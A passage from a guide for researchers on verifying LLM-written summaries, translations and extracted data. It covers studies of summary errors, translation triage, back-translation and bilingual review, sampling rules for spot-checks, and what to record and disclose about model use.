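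Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%, so the misleading summaries did more than make people unsure. Many participants seem to have adopted the wrong sign as their own memory. They still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people did no better when they knew that an AI had written the summary, or when they trusted AI less.

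Sim and colleagues put the wrong signs into the summaries themselves so that every participant saw the same error. They separately had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 of these didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Describing a video is a different task from summarising text, so that figure can't be used as an error rate for summaries of papers. The memory result is more relevant, although a researcher can reopen the paper and the participants couldn't replay the video. A researcher who uses an LLM summary as a reminder of a paper they read last month is in much the same position as the participants, unless they look at the paper again.

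Style doesn't help readers decide what to check either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants guessed whether research abstracts were written by a person, by an LLM, or by a person and then edited by an LLM, and they did no better than chance. Of 33 guesses about LLM-written abstracts, 3 were right.

How well checking a translation works depends on how well the reader knows the original language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and picked the photo that matched each message. One message was about stepping on letters and signs in many languages. Its translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a photo of a wall of handwritten notes instead of the correct one, of a decorated floor.

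The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish didn't rate faulty translations as noticeably worse than correct ones, even when the English itself was odd ("Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase"). Those 63 were split between three versions of the test, so it could have missed a weak ability to spot errors. The result for the larger group with some Spanish is more reliable, and it suggests that researchers who know a little of a language may miss changes of meaning even when they feel able to judge a translation.

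After each message, the visitors learned whether they had picked the right photo. Those who had been misled were more likely to say that they compared the Spanish with the English, but this didn't improve their choices if they lacked good Spanish. The messages were single sentences, whereas in a longer text a later sentence may contradict a mistranslation and so reveal it.

### Comparing a summary with its source

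The simplest check on a summary is to ask the model for a word-for-word quotation to support each claim, then search the paper for each quotation. Some reading tools do part of this automatically. *TreeReader* (2025) describes one that attaches a source reference to each point in a summary and shows it when the reader hovers over the point.

A researcher can quickly catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the source text. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, including invented quotations. Newer tools seem much better at copying. In a test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code each quoted about 100 articles without an error. The more likely problem now is a real quotation that doesn't support the claim.

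A summary could quote the words "Sleep increased by 24 minutes a night with light therapy" from the invented light-therapy abstract as evidence that the therapy added 24 minutes of sleep. A search would find those words in the abstract. But according to the rest of the sentence, people on the waiting list gained 9 minutes, so the therapy added about 15. The reader therefore needs to read the whole sentence, and preferably the paragraph.

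A researcher who doesn't have time to check every claim can start with those most likely to be wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that hallucinations tend to cluster, so one error is a good reason to check everything else in the same answer. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* found more errors in the last part of long summaries, so that part deserves particular attention.

Quotations can't reveal what a summary leaves out. A researcher can quickly find some omissions by reading the paper's methods and limitations sections, such as the sample sizes that GPT-5 often left out in the test on microbes and cancer.

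Reading these sections can also help a researcher correct a summary that accurately repeats an overconfident abstract. The other checks here would miss that problem because they only compare the summary with the text given to the model. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors readers catch this way, so the case for it rests on where papers put their caveats. Thelwall found that in six of eight journals the main claim was weakest in the discussion, so it makes sense to read that section too. If a paper doesn't mention a weakness, this check won't reveal it, and only knowledge of the field will help.

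### Asking a model to check a summary

A model can review its own summary, but the gains seem small when the first version is already decent. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a summary, scores it from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and coverage, and rewrites it if any score is below 4. It repeats this up to three times. Average scores across whole sets of summaries rose by at most 0.5%, but accuracy scores for weak first versions rose by as much as 33%.

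The second figure is not very reliable. For one set of medical papers, the averages before (3.00, 3.33 and 3.67) and after (4.00 and 4.33) are all multiples of one third, which suggests that only three summaries were scored. The system also keeps rewriting until the scores are high enough, so part of any rise comes from the procedure itself.

Human judges compared the first and final versions of summaries of 90 documents. They preferred the final version for coverage 97% of the time, for accuracy 62% and for clarity 46%. Self-review may therefore be more useful for finding omissions than false statements. If the final summaries were longer, their length could also explain part of the preference.

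Nguyen and colleagues also found that LLM judges agreed with people much less on research papers than on news. The best combination of judges had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores for the accuracy of news summaries, but 0.40 for summaries of research papers. The paper gives the average length of those research papers as about 27,000 words, but this is almost certainly a count of characters, because it also gives the length of one-sentence news summaries as 105 "words". The research papers were therefore probably about 4,500 words each, which is an ordinary length. All the judges were small open models, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably do better.

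Self-review has two weaknesses that a better model may not remove. A model that misread a table can misread it again. If it rewrites the summary, the researcher also has to check the whole text again, as with a polished translation. Asking instead for a list of suspected errors, with the source passage for each, avoids the second problem because the original summary stays unchanged.

The tests of data extraction showed that a second model from another company will still make some of the same mistakes as the first. A researcher can reasonably use the second model to choose which claims to look up first, but its approval is a poor reason to skip looking claims up altogether.

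### Choosing which translated passages to check

Researchers who can't read the original can use automatic checks to decide which passages a translator should review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared several of these checks. Three LLMs translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, into English. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared 3,000 of the translations with an existing human translation and found major errors in 207.

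Each check had to find those 207 without seeing the human translation. The table shows how many of the 207 an expert would catch by reviewing the 20% of translations that each check ranked as most suspicious. Reviewing a random 20% of translations would catch about 20% of the 207.

| Check | Major errors caught |
|---|---|
| Quality scores from three stronger models | 95% |
| Quality scores from models of the same class as the translators | 79% |
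| Unusual wording in the Pali, plus disagreement between the three translations | 71% |
| Back-translation into Pali | 67% |

The scoring prompt simply gave the model the Pali text and its English translation and asked for a quality score from 0 to 100. In a small trial, the quality-estimation metric COMETKiwi ranked the translations almost at random, so a researcher working with an old or rare language shouldn't assume a published metric works on it.

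The 95% is too high because the same three stronger models both scored the translations and decided which ones contained errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations himself. He found major errors in 43 of the 50 with the worst scores, and the worst 100 contained 67 of the 91 major errors he found in total. The scores from weaker models did less well by his labels too. He had picked the 500 partly for their high or low scores, so these aren't typical rates, but they show that the method does more than reproduce the models' own judgments.

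A passage with a low risk score can still have major errors. Before testing the stronger models, Metzger had ranked all the translations with a rougher measure, and 1.8% of the fifth ranked safest had major errors. A historian who can pay for an expert to read one passage in ten would do well to use a stronger model's scores to choose which ones. Any other passage that becomes important to the argument needs its own check.

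### Back-translation

In back-translation, a model translates the translation back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the original. This helps a person who can read the original but not the translation, such as an English-speaking researcher who is sending a questionnaire to Japan. A researcher reading a Japanese paper in English can't make this comparison themselves, because back-translation would give them a second Japanese text that they can't read.

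Even for the questionnaire, back-translation can hide an error. Suppose a model translates "light therapy" into German as "leichte Therapie", which means a mild or gentle therapy, instead of "Lichttherapie". Translating "leichte Therapie" back can easily give "light therapy" again, because "light" has both meanings in English. The researcher would then see the correct English term while German patients read about the wrong treatment. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated machinery manuals, cites early research in which back-translation restored the idiom "tit for tat" from a bad translation. A model may also fix a clumsy phrase when translating it back, by inferring the intended meaning.

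Translating the text back can also introduce an error. "Alertness" correctly becomes "Wachheit" in German, but "Wachheit" may come back as "wakefulness". The researcher would then worry that the questionnaire asks about lying awake, even though the German is fine. *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges that its own test of 29 languages, which uses this method, mixes the quality of the two translations. It does the back-translation in a separate request without any context, which prevents the model from simply repeating the original sentence, as it could in the same conversation.

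The evidence on whether back-translation helps people is mixed. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which it made users more confident without making their decisions more accurate, and a 2023 study in which it helped doctors detect critical errors. In the paper's own experiment, 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Half of the 20 translations contained serious errors. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids.

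| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| An LLM's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

For the question table, a model wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Differing answers pointed to a possible error. The difference in results between the question table and back-translation alone could be due to chance. With either method, fewer people abandoned a correct decision than with the LLM's explanation, probably because they could see the evidence for themselves instead of having to accept a verdict.

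People who saw a back-translation still misjudged translations more than a quarter of the time, and they were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Back-translation can therefore show that a questionnaire needs attention, but finding no problems isn't enough to approve the text. The highlights failed partly because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. They might be more useful to someone reading an English translation, but the experiment didn't test that.

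### Asking a bilingual reader

A person who reads both languages well is the best check on a translation. The museum experiment supports this, though only 36 of its visitors read both well. Such a reader can also find omissions.

A bilingual reader can still miss errors, as people who corrected machine translations for WMT26 seem to have done. Reading each original passage before its translation may help. The reader also needs to know the subject. An ordinary speaker of modern Greek, for example, couldn't judge a translation of Galen's names for minerals.

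A bilingual colleague often has time to check ten sentences, but rarely a whole book. The researcher should send the sentences that the argument depends on, with the surrounding paragraphs, and ask specific questions, such as whether the original says "may", which group a number refers to, or whether a word means "trial" or "experience".

### How many items to check

Checking a random sample can show how many errors might remain, but the result is often less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a researcher has an LLM extract eight items from each of 40 papers, producing a table of 320 cells. The researcher compares 60 randomly chosen cells with the papers and finds no errors.

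This doesn't mean that the table has no errors. If 5% of cells were wrong, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.95^60 = 0.046). A quick rule gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / number of cells checked = 3 / 60 = 5%

So up to about 16 of the 320 cells could be wrong. (The rule assumes a very large table. The exact limit for this one is 14.) One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 8%, or 25 cells. To show that no more than three cells are wrong, the researcher would have to check 168 cells, over half the table, and find no errors.

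The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If they notice only 80%, checking 60 cells is about as informative as checking 48 perfectly, and the limit rises to about 6%, or 20 cells.

Errors often cluster by paper. The limit still holds if the researcher draws cells at random from the whole table, but not if they save time by checking every cell in just eight papers. Suppose 16 wrong cells all come from two papers that the model misread completely. A random sample of 60 cells has about a 3% chance of missing them all. Checking eight whole papers covers four more cells but has a 64% chance of missing both bad papers. Even if all eight papers have no errors, as many as 11 of the 40 papers could still contain some.

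Checking at least one cell from every paper works even better against this kind of failure, because any cell from a completely misread paper will reveal the problem. If the researcher finds an error, they should check the other cells from that paper.

Errors also cluster by item. A random sample of 60 cells has only seven or eight for each of the eight items, so it may include eight countries and eight effect sizes that are all correct. In the rest of the table, the effect sizes are much more likely than the countries to be wrong. If only eight of the 40 effect sizes were checked and all eight were correct, there could again be as many as 11 errors among the 40.

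A better plan is to check every number that goes into the analysis and sample the rest. If two of the eight items are results for a meta-analysis, the researcher would check all 80 of those cells and a random 60 of the other 240 background cells. If the sample has no errors, about 12 background cells could still be wrong, but they would not directly change the pooled result.

### The least checking for each use

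No study has tested complete checking procedures for each kind of research, so the table combines the evidence on separate checks with a judgement about how serious an error would be. When the researcher can't read the original language, the last column applies in addition to the middle one.

| Use | Minimum check | Extra check for a translation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to read | Read the abstracts of a random sample of rejected papers | Have a bilingual reader look at some of the rejected papers |
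| Understanding a paper without citing it | Compare the main claim with the results and limitations | Have a stronger model score the passages that matter most |
| Citing a finding | Read the passage that reports it, and the methods and limitations | Have a bilingual reader check that passage |
| Extracting data | Look up every number used in the analysis and sample the rest | Have a bilingual reader check the names of groups, outcomes and units |
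| Quoting | Search for the exact words and read the paragraph around them | Have a bilingual reader approve the wording, and print the original beside it |
| Analysing a corpus | Code a random sample by hand for each group in the comparison | Code the sample from the originals, separately for each language |

The sampling rule works for rejected papers too. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen rejects and none of them belongs in the review, up to about 5% of the rejects might still belong there. With 2,000 rejected papers, that could be as many as 100 relevant papers, so a reviewer who needs every relevant trial should check a larger sample. A researcher who only wants a few useful papers can probably skip the check.

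For a corpus, the researcher also uses the sample to estimate the error rates needed to correct the result, so it has to include texts that no program has flagged as suspicious.

### When checking takes longer than reading

Checking every claim in a summary can easily take longer than reading the paper. If checking one claim against the paper takes three minutes and reading the paper takes 40, checking is faster only for summaries with up to 13 claims. Checking 30 claims would take an hour and a half. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* makes the similar point that careful checking may cancel out the time the tools save.

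LLM output is therefore most useful when the source is long and the researcher needs little from it, such as three figures from a 300-page report. It helps least when the researcher needs most of a short source, such as an important eight-page paper or a letter that a bilingual colleague could translate in the time it takes to correct the machine translation.

Reading the source also builds understanding that checking a summary doesn't. dig.watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports on seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from a chatbot or from ordinary web searches. The chatbot users learned faster but knew less afterwards. The advice they wrote contained fewer concrete facts, and raters found it less informative and less trustworthy. The topics were everyday ones, but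 the result probably matters to a researcher who has to explain or criticise a paper, and less to one who only needs a number from it.

### What to record and disclose

A researcher should record the details while doing the work, because it may be impossible to recover them once a company has replaced the model. The record should include:

- the tool, the exact model version and the date
- the full prompt, along with any glossary and any settings the researcher changed
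- the files the model received, and whether it read the PDF or extracted text
- the original output, saved before anyone corrected it
- who checked what, how they chose it, and how many errors they found

The last item is the easiest to leave out and the most useful to readers. "The authors verified all output" could mean an afternoon with the papers or a quick look at a table. The conditions set by Cochrane and its partners already cover most of the other items. For the table of 320 cells, an adequate statement might be:

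> On 14 October 2026 we used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract eight items from each of 40 papers, supplied as PDFs. The prompt is in Appendix 2. One reviewer compared all 80 outcome values with the papers and corrected three. She also compared 60 of the other 240 values, picked at random, and found no errors (95% upper confidence limit for the error rate, 5%).

If the papers had been in Chinese, the statement should also say who could read Chinese and whether that person worked from the originals or the translations.
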